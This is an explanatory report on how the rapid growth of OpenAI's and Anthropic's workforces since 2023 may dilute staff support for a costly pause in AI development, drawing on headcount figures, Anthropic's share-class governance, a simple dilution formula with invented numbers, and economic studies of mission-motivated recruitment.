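# How Growth and Hiring Change What AI Company Staff Think About Safety and Pausing

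## Why does it matter what an AI company's staff think about a pause?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its day. The main examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google DeepMind and Meta do similar work inside much larger businesses. Some of the people who run these companies think their product could lead to catastrophe. Anthropic's filing for its November 2026 stock market listing includes warnings about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

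A company could respond to such a risk by pausing for a while. Executives and directors would make that decision, but they would have to carry it out with employees who may or may not agree. OpenAI and Anthropic each grew from a few hundred employees or fewer when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 to thousands by 2026. A company's pause support share is the fraction of its employees who would back a given pause.

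### What a pause would involve

A company can halt a training run, the weeks or months of computation that produce a new model, or finish the model and withhold it from customers. A costly pause is a halt or delay of either kind that loses the company revenue, market position or its technical lead. A week's delay to fix a bug does not count, because nobody gives up much by supporting it.

Anthropic's finances give some idea of what a pause could cost. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the company's contractual commitments for the twelve months after September 30, 2026 at about $70.7 billion, out of roughly $900 billion over a longer period, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure. Pausing a training run would not by itself cancel these commitments, though the company could presumably use some of the idle chips to serve paying customers. Falling behind a rival can also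 slow revenue growth. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's October review of the listing documents, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. It attributes the slowdown from earlier growth partly to a few months when Anthropic's models seemed worse than OpenAI's. A deliberate pause of the same length could plausibly slow growth more.

The question of a pause depends on what rivals do in the meantime. In a unilateral pause, one company stops whatever its rivals do. In a conditional pause, a company stops only if its rivals verifiably do the same. Verification is the hard part, because someone has to be able to check that a competitor isn't secretly training a model on its chips.

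The argument for pausing alone is that a company controls its own conduct and can start tomorrow, without a treaty or an inspector. The usual objection is that the others would carry on, so a less careful developer would build the same dangerous system slightly later, and the company that stopped would lose its influence over how the others behave. A conditional pause, in which a company stops only if the others do, avoids that problem, but if every company waits for the rest, nobody stops. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October filing as a commitment only to a conditional pause. By his account, the company would accept outside evaluators working inside it, but it treats the rest of any slowdown as something the whole industry must do together. An employee could agree with that position and still vote against stopping alone.

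### How staff opinion reaches the decision

Staff have much of their influence before they do anything, because executives try to guess how they would react to a pause. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned four days later, after what *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) calls an "unprecedented employee revolt" and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving the board. Any board that wanted to impose an unpopular pause would remember this, although the dispute was not about a pause.

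Skilled employees can also withhold their work by declining a project or resigning. People usually imagine worried researchers doing this to slow a company down, but researchers who oppose a pause can undermine it just as effectively. They can take their knowledge to a competitor that is still training models, and if enough of them do, the pause will have moved the work to competitors without making anyone safer.

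Staff can also speak in public, which reaches legislators and journalists. In July 2026 staff at several labs signed Pacing the Frontier, a statement that asked the US government to help build tools for slowing automated AI development. One signatory was Ben Mann, whose seniority makes his signature harder to dismiss than a junior engineer's resignation letter. He has been at Anthropic since its founding in January 2021 and co-leads its experimental arm (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

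Contracts can keep former staff from speaking out. A critic's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, reports that Anthropic put concealed non-disparagement and non-disclosure clauses into severance agreements, and backed off only after the public had criticised OpenAI for a similar practice. The post is hostile and relies on the accounts of former employees, but if it is right, the silence of people who left in those years is poor evidence that they left satisfied. It also complains that Anthropic had no worked-out procedure for deciding when to stop scaling up its models. Without a procedure, the decision depends more on how the people making it feel at the time.

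### Anthropic's employee vote

Unlike most companies, Anthropic also gave its staff a formal vote when it went public. The vote is complicated because the company divided its stock into five classes with very different powers.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of other people affected by the company's conduct, and a stated public purpose. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects most of the directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust's five trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company.

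| Class | Who holds it | What the holder votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders, including the co-founders | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote between them |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote; this elects three of the seven directors |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election of the other four directors |
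| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" |

The last phrase comes from the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26. Class E shares give employees a vote but no economic rights. Anthropic does not list the limited matters on the cover, and refers readers to later chapters on governance and capital stock. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter's guide to the share classes, describes what employees vote on as "specified protections."

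Mowshowitz goes further, writing in his list of takeaways that the founders will largely run Anthropic through their Class F share, and that "with the employees they can overrule" the Trust. This is one commentator's reading of a very long legal document, and much depends on how large a majority of Class E is needed and on which proposals. But his reading fits the arithmetic. The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so they would not need the employees for anything that vote could settle. If they need the employees to overrule the Trust, then employee consent must be a separate requirement for changing the Trust's powers. That would also explain the word "protections."

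There has been some way to override the trustees from early on. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the same forum, collected early statements on the subject, including a remark from people who wrote about the Trust's design that a supermajority of stockholders could amend it, as "a kind of failsafe." In June, Fortune (2026) still described Anthropic's investors as having such a power. In early October, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) reported in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that nothing in the company's charter let other shareholders override the trustees. Under the charter, the Trust's special stock could be converted into ordinary shares only with the trustees' consent. loops concluded that any mechanism for dismantling the Trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. On Mowshowitz's reading, an override now depends on the founders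 and employees.

If he is right, the employee vote would matter in one situation, a serious dispute between the founders and the Trust. Suppose the four of seven directors whom the Trust elected want a long pause that the founders consider ruinous. The founders could avoid it only with the employees' support, so a workforce that favoured the pause would protect the Trust, while one that opposed it would help push the Trust aside. The founders might instead be the ones who want to pause, and the trustees the ones who do not. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body," and its members include a former Federal Reserve chairman and the head of a national security think tank, so it is not obvious which side the trustees would take.

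None of these accounts describes a way for employees to start a pause. Management decides what to train and release, under a board elected by the founders and the Trust. According to Popular AI, even the Trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. This arrangement may not last. Lichtenberg explains that the founders lose their share in electing the board once their joint company has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on.

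Mann's position shows how oddly the prospectus separates founders from employees. The footnote that Dina reports excludes him from the founders' voting company, and the document's other references to co-founders do not include him. Read literally, the prospectus places him among the employees who receive Class E, even though he has worked at the AI company since the first month.

### How many supporters, and which ones

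In a ballot like the Class E vote, the share of staff who would back a pause is what counts, at least if employees hold similar numbers of votes. For other purposes, the number of supporters may matter more. Suppose 200 of a company's 500 employees would support a six-month halt, and after the company grows to 5,000 employees, 500 would. The share has dropped from 40% to 10%, but the number of supporters has more than doubled, so more people could sign an open letter, refuse an assignment, or staff a safety team. The other 4,500 employees would not support the halt, and an executive wondering whether the company could stay intact through it will think mostly about them.

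Who the supporters are may matter more than either figure. If forty people know how to keep a very large training run from failing and fifteen of them decline to do it, the run will be delayed. A thousand salespeople cannot stop a training run, although they can tell executives what a pause would cost. In the extreme case, Anthropic's charter lets seven people outvote all the other shareholders on general matters.

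However, a handful of researchers can more easily delay something than keep a pause going. A delay only requires some of them to refuse, while keeping a pause going requires nearly all of them to stay, including those who think the pause is a mistake.

Staff influence is also increasingly limited because AI does more of the work. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, so engineers who refuse to write code are withholding work that the company now gets mostly from AI. That does not reduce their influence by 90%, since people still direct and review the work, and lines of code are a bad measure of judgement. More likely, influence shifts towards the few people who choose the experiments and control access to the computers. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop," meaning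 AI that improves AI. A walkout would achieve less as the company gets closer to that.

### Three opinions that are easy to confuse

A person can believe that AI is dangerous, want the whole industry to slow down, or back a pause by their own employer. They can hold any one of these views without the others.

Many people have joined a frontier lab because they think AI is dangerous and would rather careful people built it first. They may oppose any slowdown that lets a less careful rival catch up. Others may want every lab to stop at once but think it pointless for theirs to stop alone. An engineer with no fear of human extinction might support halting their own company's next model for three months because its security is bad.

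In its filing, as Lichtenberg and Mowshowitz describe it, Anthropic warns of existential risk and is open to slowing down across the industry, but does not promise to slow down alone. Mowshowitz also thinks the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, as one would expect in a document for investors. Similarly, Mann's signature on a request to the US government is evidence that he wants help building the means for a wider slowdown, but it does not show whether he would have Anthropic stop while OpenAI kept going.

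The third opinion would determine whether a costly pause could survive the staff's reaction, but it has the least direct evidence. No known published survey has put the question to a representative sample of lab employees. A good survey question would have to specify the length of the pause, the likely loss, and whether competitors were stopping too, because an employee could support a pause that cost the company nothing and that everyone joined, yet oppose almost any pause the company is likely to face.

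## How fast have the companies grown, and what does growth do to staff opinion?

Most staff at both companies joined recently, so the share who support a pause now depends largely on the views of recent hires. Headcounts don't measure how many staff would support one.

The available counts fall at irregular dates:

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 375 (February) | 85 (start of the year) |
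| Late 2023 | 770 | 300 |
| End of 2024 | – | about 940 |
| Autumn 2025 | – | about 1,800 (an estimate) |
| March 2026 | about 4,500 | – |
| September 30, 2026 | – | about 5,300 |
| End of 2026 | about 8,000 (a plan) | – |

The earliest figures date from a few weeks or months after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. All four figures for 2023 come from *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, a newsletter from The Information. Cohere, which develops language models, grew from 150 people to 275 that year, and Synthesia, which makes video-generation software, grew from 139 to 300. Anthropic started the year as the smallest of the four and grew fastest.

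EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) draws on the prospectus for Anthropic's later employee counts. The count of 5,300 fits the company's accounts. At $6.6 million per employee, it implies revenue of about $35 billion over the twelve months to September 2026. Anthropic took in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, which leaves a plausible figure of about $2 billion for the last quarter of 2025.

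The estimate for autumn 2025, about 1,800 staff, is rougher. It is a third of 5,300, because 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026) reports that Anthropic had tripled in size over the past year. That article is a Chinese news report on *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), an internal study of the company's workforce.

OpenAI's 2026 headcount figures come from the Financial Times, which cited two unnamed people. *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) repeated the figures and got no immediate comment from the company. The figure of 8,000 staff is a target, which OpenAI may have missed or passed.

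On average, OpenAI's staff slightly more than doubled each year between February 2023 and March 2026. Anthropic's staff roughly tripled each year from the start of 2023 to September 2026. In the last year of that period, Anthropic added about 290 people a month, nearly as many as it had employed in late 2023. OpenAI's plan implies adding about 375 people a month from March to December 2026, as many as it employed in February 2023.

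Anthropic tried slowing its hiring in 2024, but only briefly. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in November 2024 that the company had grown from about 300 people to 800 in the first seven or eight months of the year, then more slowly to between 900 and 950. Its staff nearly doubled by the following autumn and then tripled.

Growth this fast means that much of the staff is new. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that the median employee has been at Anthropic for roughly nine months. This is his own estimate, not a company figure, but a simple calculation gives a similar result. A staff that grows at a steady percentage rate from 940 to 5,300 in 21 months doubles about every eight months, so about half of the employees must have arrived in the last eight months,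 even if nobody left. Departures would shorten the median further, because the company has to replace the people who leave with newer ones.

### Which jobs the new people fill

Technical teams fell from 61% to 56% of Anthropic's staff but remained a majority, according to *Anthropic наймає досвічених співробітників та уникає молоді* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report on the company's workforce study. Anthropic attributed the drop to the normal expansion of business functions as a company grows and to coding tools that let non-technical employees build software.

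But technical jobs account for more than half of the growth. If the 61% describes the 940 people at the end of 2024, and the 56% describes the 5,300 of September 2026, then about 2,400 of the 4,360 additional jobs were technical, or 55%. If the 61% describes the company a year before the study, the proportion is 53%. The remaining jobs include lawyers, accountants and recruiters as well as commercial staff (people who sell or market the product or get it working for customers), so commercial staff probably make up well under half of the newcomers. However, "technical" also covers people such as engineers who build billing software, who don't have much to do with research or safety.

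The change in job mix also can't explain a large fall in support for a pause. Suppose that 50% of technical staff and 20% of everyone else would back some pause (invented figures). A drop in the technical share of staff from 61% to 56% would then lower support across the company from 38.3% to 36.8%. Even if every technical employee backed the pause and nobody else did, support would fall by only five percentage points. Any larger fall over the same period would mean that recent hires differ from earlier hires in the same kinds of job, or that people changed their minds.

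The mix of roles probably shifted more in 2023 and 2024, since a company of 85 people with almost nothing to sell has little use for a sales team. No figures for those years show how much it shifted.

Technical recruits have also become more senior. Since early 2025, the junior share of technical hires has dropped from 27% to 9%, and the junior share of all technical staff from 21% to 14%. Wilmers and colleagues found that hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement, and less on technical expertise in a particular field. The effect on opinion about a pause is unclear. Experienced engineers usually have savings and other job offers, so they can more easily refuse work they think is dangerous, but many have also spent a decade at companies where their job was to ship products on time.

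Anthropic would presumably have hired even more people without its own product. By August 2026, the AI agents its employees directed worked six hours for every hour the employees worked, and each salesperson was closing more deals than before. 华尔街见闻 reports that in an internal survey in April, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had cut their hiring because of AI. Agents don't vote or sign petitions, so a company that grows by running more agents changes the balance of opinion among its staff less than one that grows by hiring.

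OpenAI's job mix is harder to determine because the reports list kinds of jobs but not how many of each. Tetley lists product development, engineering, research and sales as the main areas for the roughly 3,500 planned additions. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* adds specialists in "technical ambassadorship," who help business customers fit OpenAI's tools into their own systems. It links much of the hiring to Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running AI agents inside companies, which needs people on the customer's premises. Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) also links the plan to business sales, where OpenAI had been losing customers to Anthropic. Some of this commercial work goes to partners such as the consulting firm McKinsey, whose employees don't count as OpenAI staff.

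OpenAI has also bought companies. In March 2026 it announced deals to buy Astral, which makes tools for programmers, and Promptfoo, which tests the security of AI agents, after buying several start-ups the year before. People who join this way may never have applied to work at an AI lab, so the reasons people typically apply to OpenAI, such as the mission or the money, are a poor guide to their views.

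Tetley reports that OpenAI has expanded its San Francisco offices to over a million square feet. Anthropic is headquartered in the same city, so a lab researcher there who disagrees with a decision can change employers without moving house, whether they want a pause or oppose one.

### How few of the early staff could remain

Employees from early 2023 were a small minority at both OpenAI and Anthropic by 2026. If all 375 people who worked at OpenAI in February 2023 had stayed until March 2026, they would have made up about 8% of its staff. Anthropic's 85 employees from the start of 2023 could have made up at most 1.6% of the 5,300 people it employed in September 2026. The real shares are lower because some of these people have left.

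People already employed in late 2023, or even at the end of 2024, can be only a small share of staff in 2026. The 300 people at Anthropic in late 2023 could be at most 6% of its 2026 staff, and the 940 at the end of 2024 at most 18%. OpenAI's 770 from late 2023 could be at most 17% of its staff in March 2026, and that maximum has since fallen below 10% if the company did reach 8,000 by the end of the year.

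Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, the loose network of researchers and policy people who work on preventing AI disasters. A reputation as a company of worried researchers, based on those early employees, could be entirely accurate about 2022 and still describe only a few dozen of the people who work there now.

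The ceiling applies only to early employees. Newcomers can support a pause too, and a majority would need many of them. A majority of Anthropic's 5,300 employees is about 2,650 people. If all 940 employees from the end of 2024 had stayed and backed a particular pause, a majority would still require about 1,700 of the 4,360 people who came later, or 39%. If only 60% of the older staff backed the pause, a majority would require 48% of the newer staff. At OpenAI in March 2026, the share of newer staff needed is 40%, if everyone from late 2023 is counted as a supporter.

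Longtime employees are now too few to win a staff vote at either company on their own. At least four in five of the employees eligible for Anthropic's Class E vote have probably joined since the start of 2025.

### The arithmetic of dilution

Dilution is the drop in a group's share of the staff when newcomers who differ from it join. The size of the drop depends on how many people leave, how many join, and how different the newcomers are.

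Take a company of *N* people, of whom a share *p* would back a particular pause. Over a year, a share *a* of the staff leave. If supporters and non-supporters leave at the same rate, (1 − *a*)*N* people remain, and *p*(1 − *a*)*N* of them are supporters. The company then hires *H* people, of whom a share *q* would back the pause, which adds *qH* supporters. Dividing all the supporters by all the staff gives the new share, *p′*:

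*p′* = (*p*(1 − *a*)*N* + *qH*) / ((1 − *a*)*N* + *H*)

This is just a weighted average of the old staff's support and the newcomers' support. It is easier to see if *w* stands for the newcomers' share of the enlarged staff, which is *H* / ((1 − *a*)*N* + *H*). The formula then becomes:

*p′* = *p* − *w*(*p* − *q*)

The fall in support equals the newcomers' share of the staff times the gap in support between existing staff and newcomers. If newcomers are half the staff and their support is 30 points lower, overall support drops by 15 points.

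This example uses invented numbers. A company has 1,000 employees, and 600 of them (60%) would back a six-month halt. Over a year, 10% of supporters and 10% of everyone else leave, so 900 people remain, including 540 supporters. The company hires 2,100 people, of whom 420 (20%) would back the halt. It now has 3,000 employees and 960 supporters, so support has fallen from 60% to 32%. The shorter formula also gives a 28-point fall, because newcomers are 70% of the staff and their support is 40 points lower than that of existing staff.

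The number of supporters rose by more than half in the same year, because 420 supporters joined and 60 left. The number will rise at almost any growing company unless nearly all of its recruits oppose a pause.

The example assumed that supporters and opponents leave at the same rate. If all 100 leavers had been supporters, the final figure would have been 30.7% instead of 32%. If all 100 had been opponents, it would have been 34%. Even completely one-sided departures would therefore change the result by at most two points, while hiring changed it by 28. Resignations may matter a great deal if the people who leave were running something important, but a company that triples in size changes its balance of opinion mostly through hiring.

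If the invented company keeps growing at the same rate, with the same departures and kind of recruit, support falls from 32% to 23.6% after the second year and 21.1% after the third. It then settles towards 20%, the level among recruits. Within about three years, less time than has passed since ChatGPT appeared, the views of the original 1,000 people have little effect on the company's overall level of support.

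The formula also assumes that nobody changes their mind, though a serious accident or a colleague's argument might persuade some people. In the example, 2,040 employees do not back the halt after the hiring. If a tenth of them (204 people) change their minds, support recovers to 38.8%. Getting back to 60% takes 1,800 supporters, so 840 people, or 41% of the 2,040, would have to switch. A frightening event could persuade that many, but a company that relied on this would need such an event to happen.

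The same arithmetic applies to teams within a company. A team that runs the largest training jobs may have grown much less than the sales department. If so, its longer-serving members still make up a larger share of it, and its opinion will have changed less. Since such a team can delay a training run by refusing to work on it, its own *p* and *q* could matter more than the company's.

### What the real numbers allow

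The real headcounts give a minimum for *w*. Of Anthropic's 5,300 employees in September 2026, at least 4,360 (82%) had joined since the end of 2024. At least 83% of OpenAI's employees in March 2026 had joined since late 2023. Both shares are higher than the 70% in the invented example, although they cover about two years instead of one.

The table below shows different guesses about opinion, with *w* at 82%. The headcounts are Anthropic's, but the levels of support are invented. The table assumes that nobody left and nobody changed their mind.

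| Support among staff of end-2024 | Support among later hires | Support across the whole company |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 52% |
| 60% | 20% | 27% |
| 60% | 10% | 19% |
| 30% | 50% | 46% |
| 30% | 20% | 22% |
| 30% | 10% | 14% |

Halving support among the older staff, from 60% to 30%, lowers total support by about five points in every case. Lowering support among newcomers from 50% to 10% lowers it by 33 points. For estimating what Anthropic's staff think in late 2026, it is therefore much more useful to know who has joined since 2024 than what the staff thought then.

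There is no direct figure for *q* at either company. Roughly 54% of Anthropic's net growth was in technical jobs, so one could estimate its *q* by guessing how many technical and other newcomers would back a pause. If 30% of technical newcomers and 10% of the others would, *q* is about 21%, close to the invented example. But this result depends on the two guesses, and evidence about the values of recruits and leavers is mostly indirect.

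No one has measured *p* either. People who worried about AI may have made up most of Anthropic's staff in 2022, but some of them had joined to keep a careful company in the race. So *p* might have been quite low for a unilateral pause even when the company was tiny, while support for a conditional pause could have been very high.

The headcounts show only the net change in staff, so they also don't give the departure rate *a*, but this makes little difference. If a quarter of the 940 people employed at the end of 2024 have left, the newcomers' share rises from 82% to 87%, and *q* matters slightly more.

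Persuasion may be the least certain of growth's effects on staff opinion, because it can push people either way. Growth itself also raises the cost of a pause. Anthropic's revenue per employee was $1.4 million in the year to September 2025 and $6.6 million a year later. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, notes that the later figure is only slightly below that of the chipmaker Nvidia. An employee who favoured a six-month halt in 2023 was thinking about a company with little revenue to lose. By 2026 the same halt would cost much more, so that person might reasonably have changed their answer without becoming any less worried about AI.

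Employees also now own more of the company that a halt would damage. Anthropic spent $1.9 billion more on stock for its staff in the first half of 2026 than in the same period a year earlier, and $510 million more on cash pay. The company attributed both increases to headcount growth. Kedrosky points out that people who joined at different times got their stock at very different prices, so a fall in the share price wouldn't hurt everyone equally.

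Newcomers may be easier to persuade than veterans, since they have spent less time defending the company's strategy. But new recruits usually pick up a company's attitudes from colleagues, and in a company that has just tripled, at least two out of three colleagues are new too. This fits the accounts of Nolan's sources, including three former employees, who describe Anthropic as struggling at times to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew, though their accounts can't establish how many people's opinions changed.

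### When growth does not dilute support

Growth dilutes support for a pause only if the share of recruits who back one (*q*) is lower than the share of existing staff who do (*p*). If the shares are equal, the company can grow tenfold without changing its overall level of support, and if recruits are more supportive, growth raises it. The last case could happen because early employees of a safety-minded lab may have thought hard about why their company should keep going. Someone who joins in 2026, after several years of public argument about AI risk and without a settled view of why their employer has to be in the lead, might find it easier to support a short pause.

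Recruitment can keep *q* near *p* in two ways. First, staff often recommend people they know and sit in on interviews, so a company full of pause supporters may hire more of them without trying to. This would slow dilution at first, but speed it up once supporters are a minority of staff and therefore of interviewers. Second, managers can deliberately select for attitudes to safety, though this gets harder when they need to hire 290 people a month.

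Growth can also dilute support by only a few points when *p* starts small. If 15% of a company's staff backed a unilateral pause in 2023, support could fall by at most 15 points even if no later recruit agreed with them, and whatever stopped the company from pausing in 2026 would have stopped it in 2023 as well. But early support for a conditional pause may have been 60% or 80%, and growth could have removed most of it.

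## Who chooses to join, who gets hired and who leaves?

Whether recruits are less willing than existing staff to back a pause depends on who applies and which applicants the company picks. Departures also change the mix of views among staff. There is little direct evidence from inside the labs, so the best sources are organisational psychology, an economic model of workers who believe in their employer's purpose, and experiments in recruiting health workers and civil servants.

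### Why organisations fill up with similar people

In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider argued that the attributes of an organisation's people determine how it behaves. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) describes his account as a cycle in which people want to work with others like themselves, organisations choose applicants who resemble their current members, and employees who don't fit in leave. Schneider expected this cycle, known as attraction-selection-attrition, to make an organisation more uniform over time.

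At Anthropic, the cycle might have begun with founders who worried about AI catastrophe, attracted applicants with the same worry and liked them in interviews, while colleagues who tired of the subject left. A lab could keep its attitudes through a lot of growth this way, at least until newcomers do most of the interviewing.

Researchers have cited Schneider's theory far more often than they have tested it. Van Iddekinge, Harrison and colleagues (2025), in *Do the People Make the Place?*, reviewed more than 6,000 articles that cited it. Only 321 studies based hypotheses on the theory, 77 of those tested any part of it, and just one directly tested whether the cycle makes organisations more uniform. An early experiment, *Do People Make the Place?*, asked subjects to choose between job offers from two organisations. The two groups differed in their need for achievement but in none of the other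 needs on the questionnaire. This is weak support for the idea that employers attract distinct types, and the choice did not involve an issue as divisive as AI risk.

### A model of workers who share the mission

Economists have studied the same subject through pay. In *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, Besley and Ghatak (2005) modelled an employer and a worker whose project either succeeds or fails. The worker's effort, *e*, equals the probability of success and costs the worker *e*²/2. If the project succeeds, the employer gains *π* and pays the worker a bonus, *b*. A worker who believes in the mission also gets satisfaction worth *θ* from success. *θ* is highest when the employer and the worker share the same mission, and zero for someone who works only for money.

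The worker chooses the effort that maximises *e*(*b* + *θ*) − *e*²/2, which is *e* = *b* + *θ*. Belief therefore produces as much effort as an equal bonus, at no cost to the employer. If the worker has no attractive alternative and values success less than the employer does, the employer's best bonus is (*π* − *θ*)/2.

Suppose *π* is 0.6. A worker with no interest in the mission gets a bonus of 0.3 and supplies an effort of 0.3, which leaves the employer an expected 0.09 before it pays the fixed wage. A believer with a *θ* of 0.2 gets a bonus of only 0.2 but supplies an effort of 0.4, which leaves the employer 0.16. Employers and workers both have reason to look for a partner with the same mission. In the model, those who share a mission always end up together, because under any other arrangement some employer and worker could both do better by pairing up.

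Good outside offers raise the bonus, which then has to match what the worker could earn elsewhere, minus *θ*. This case fits the labs better, because an engineer at Anthropic can often get an offer from OpenAI, Google or Meta. Believers still accept less than other workers would, but their employer has to pay them more whenever commercial offers improve.

Besley and Ghatak assume that employers can see who believes in the mission, but a real lab can't. Once its pay matches the best alternatives, people who don't care about the mission have good reason to apply and to claim that they care.

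In the model, staff who believe in the mission can also make an organisation hard to redirect. If a new policy raised *π* from 0.6 to 0.65, but staff disliked it so much that *θ* fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the employer's expected gain would drop from 0.16 to about 0.14. Even a selfish employer would therefore abandon the policy. Besley and Ghatak use this reasoning to explain why public bureaucracies resist innovation.

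In a lab, the same resistance could protect a pause or prevent one. Engineers who joined to build safe AI before someone careless builds the dangerous kind might see a halt as abandoning the mission, while those who expected the company to stop when its models became dangerous would see continuing that way. An observer would need to know which mission the staff think they joined for before treating their commitment as support for a pause.

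An employer may also adjust its mission to suit its staff. In one example from Besley and Ghatak, the employer writes the mission into the contract, and its best choice is halfway between its own ideal and the worker's. Recruits who care less about caution could therefore change a lab's policy without voting on it.

### Does better pay attract less public-spirited people?

A common worry about the labs is that high pay attracts people who come for the money. Economists have tested the general idea by varying the ads for real jobs and checking whether applicants are prosocial, meaning willing to give something up to help others.

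For *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020), Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues worked with Zambia's government as it recruited two community health workers for each of 167 communities. In a randomly chosen half of 48 districts, posters promoted the chance of a career in the health service, with possible promotion to nurse or clinical officer. In the other half, posters invited people to serve their community. Everyone hired then received the same training and the same information about promotion, so later differences in performance should reflect who had applied and who had been chosen.

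The career posters drew applicants with better exam results, with an average score of 24.8 against 23.3. These applicants averaged lower on prosociality, 2.34 against 2.51, on a measure that combined wanting to stay in the community with feeling that its interests were one's own. That gap could easily be chance (*p* = 0.24). Among the people local panels hired, both groups averaged 2.55. The recruits from the career districts made 29% more household visits over 18 months, and the share of underweight young children in their areas fell by 25%.

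Ashraf and colleagues argue that the gap disappeared because talented people give up more to take the job. A very able person could earn more in private work, so one who applies for a modestly paid health job probably cares a lot about health. Less able applicants have worse alternatives and may apply only for the promotion prospects. The panels hired mostly from the most able applicants, who were equally prosocial in both groups.

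Erika Deserranno found the opposite in Uganda, where the charity BRAC was recruiting women to provide basic health care in their villages and sell household goods for a small profit. Deserranno (2015), in *Essays in Development Economics*, varied only how the charity described the earnings. According to *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, some leaflets mentioned earnings of up to 200,000 shillings a month (about $59), some up to 30,000 and some at least 7,000. These were the maximum, average and minimum earnings of women already doing the job, so every leaflet was accurate.

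The high pay figure attracted about three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the low one, but it discouraged the most committed women. Those who had volunteered in health care were 36% less likely to apply when they saw the high figure, while those who had never done so were three times as likely. BRAC tried to choose people who cared about the community, but its recruits still differed between the high-pay and low-pay villages. When they could donate privately to a health charity, the women hired from the high-pay villages gave 55% less than those from the low-pay villages. They were also about 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years.

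Some of the women from the high-pay villages probably quit out of disappointment, because they had expected to earn more than they did. But the difference shrank by 40% and lost statistical significance when Deserranno controlled for prosociality, so the type of recruit seems to have mattered too.

Two more experiments suggest smaller effects. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) randomly assigned recruitment sites for civil service jobs in Mexico to offer a salary of either 3,750 or 5,000 pesos a month. The higher salary attracted better-qualified candidates who were just as prosocial. In Sierra Leone, according to the slides *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, changing how health workers were recruited had little effect, but financial incentives and community monitoring made a difference.

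The Zambian and Ugandan results differ partly because of what applicants already knew. BRAC and the job were both new to the Ugandan villages, and half the work was selling things, so advertising high pay made it look like a sales job. It also made people 17% more likely to think that the women did it for money. Deserranno argues that pay wouldn't have this effect in a familiar job. Zambian villagers already know what nurses do, so they can still see that the job is useful when a poster mentions promotion.

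The two programmes also selected candidates differently. The Zambian panels interviewed nearly five people per post and gave most weight to exam results. BRAC chose from two or three per post, so one discouraged volunteer could change who got the job. Deserranno also notes that education varied little among the Ugandan women, which limited how far higher pay could attract more able candidates.

The labs resemble the Zambian case in that most engineers have a fairly clear idea of what OpenAI does, and a famous company can choose from a large pool of applicants. But the explanation for why the ablest Zambian applicants were also prosocial depends on the job paying less than they could earn elsewhere. An engineer who joined Anthropic in 2021, when it was a new company without a product, may well have given up better and safer pay. By late 2026, a lab with publicly traded stock may be the best-paid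 option its recruits have. If so, they give up no pay by joining, and their decision to join is much weaker evidence about their motives.

A prosocial engineer who thinks AI will cure diseases might see a six-month pause as six more months of preventable deaths and oppose it. The experiments are therefore better evidence of whether the labs still hire people who care about others than of what those people would do about a pause.

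### The people who never apply

Some people join a lab because AI worries them, but those who think nobody should build it mostly don't apply. Self-selection can therefore make a lab's staff more worried about AI than the profession as a whole, yet less willing to stop building it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 engineers could do the work. Of these, 2,000 think no company should be building such systems, 3,000 are worried but want careful people involved, and 5,000 are not especially worried. All of the opponents, half of the worried engineers and a tenth of the unworried ones would support a pause, which comes to 40% of the profession.

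Suppose that none of the opponents apply to a lab, while a fifth of the worried and a tenth of the unworried do. The lab gets 1,100 applications, 55% of them from worried people, a higher share than in the profession. But only 350 of the applicants, or 32%, would back a pause.

If the lab favours worried applicants, hiring 200 of the 600 who are worried and 100 of the 500 who aren't, two-thirds of its recruits are worried and 37% would back a pause. That is still less than the 40% across the profession, because the lab can't hire people who never applied.

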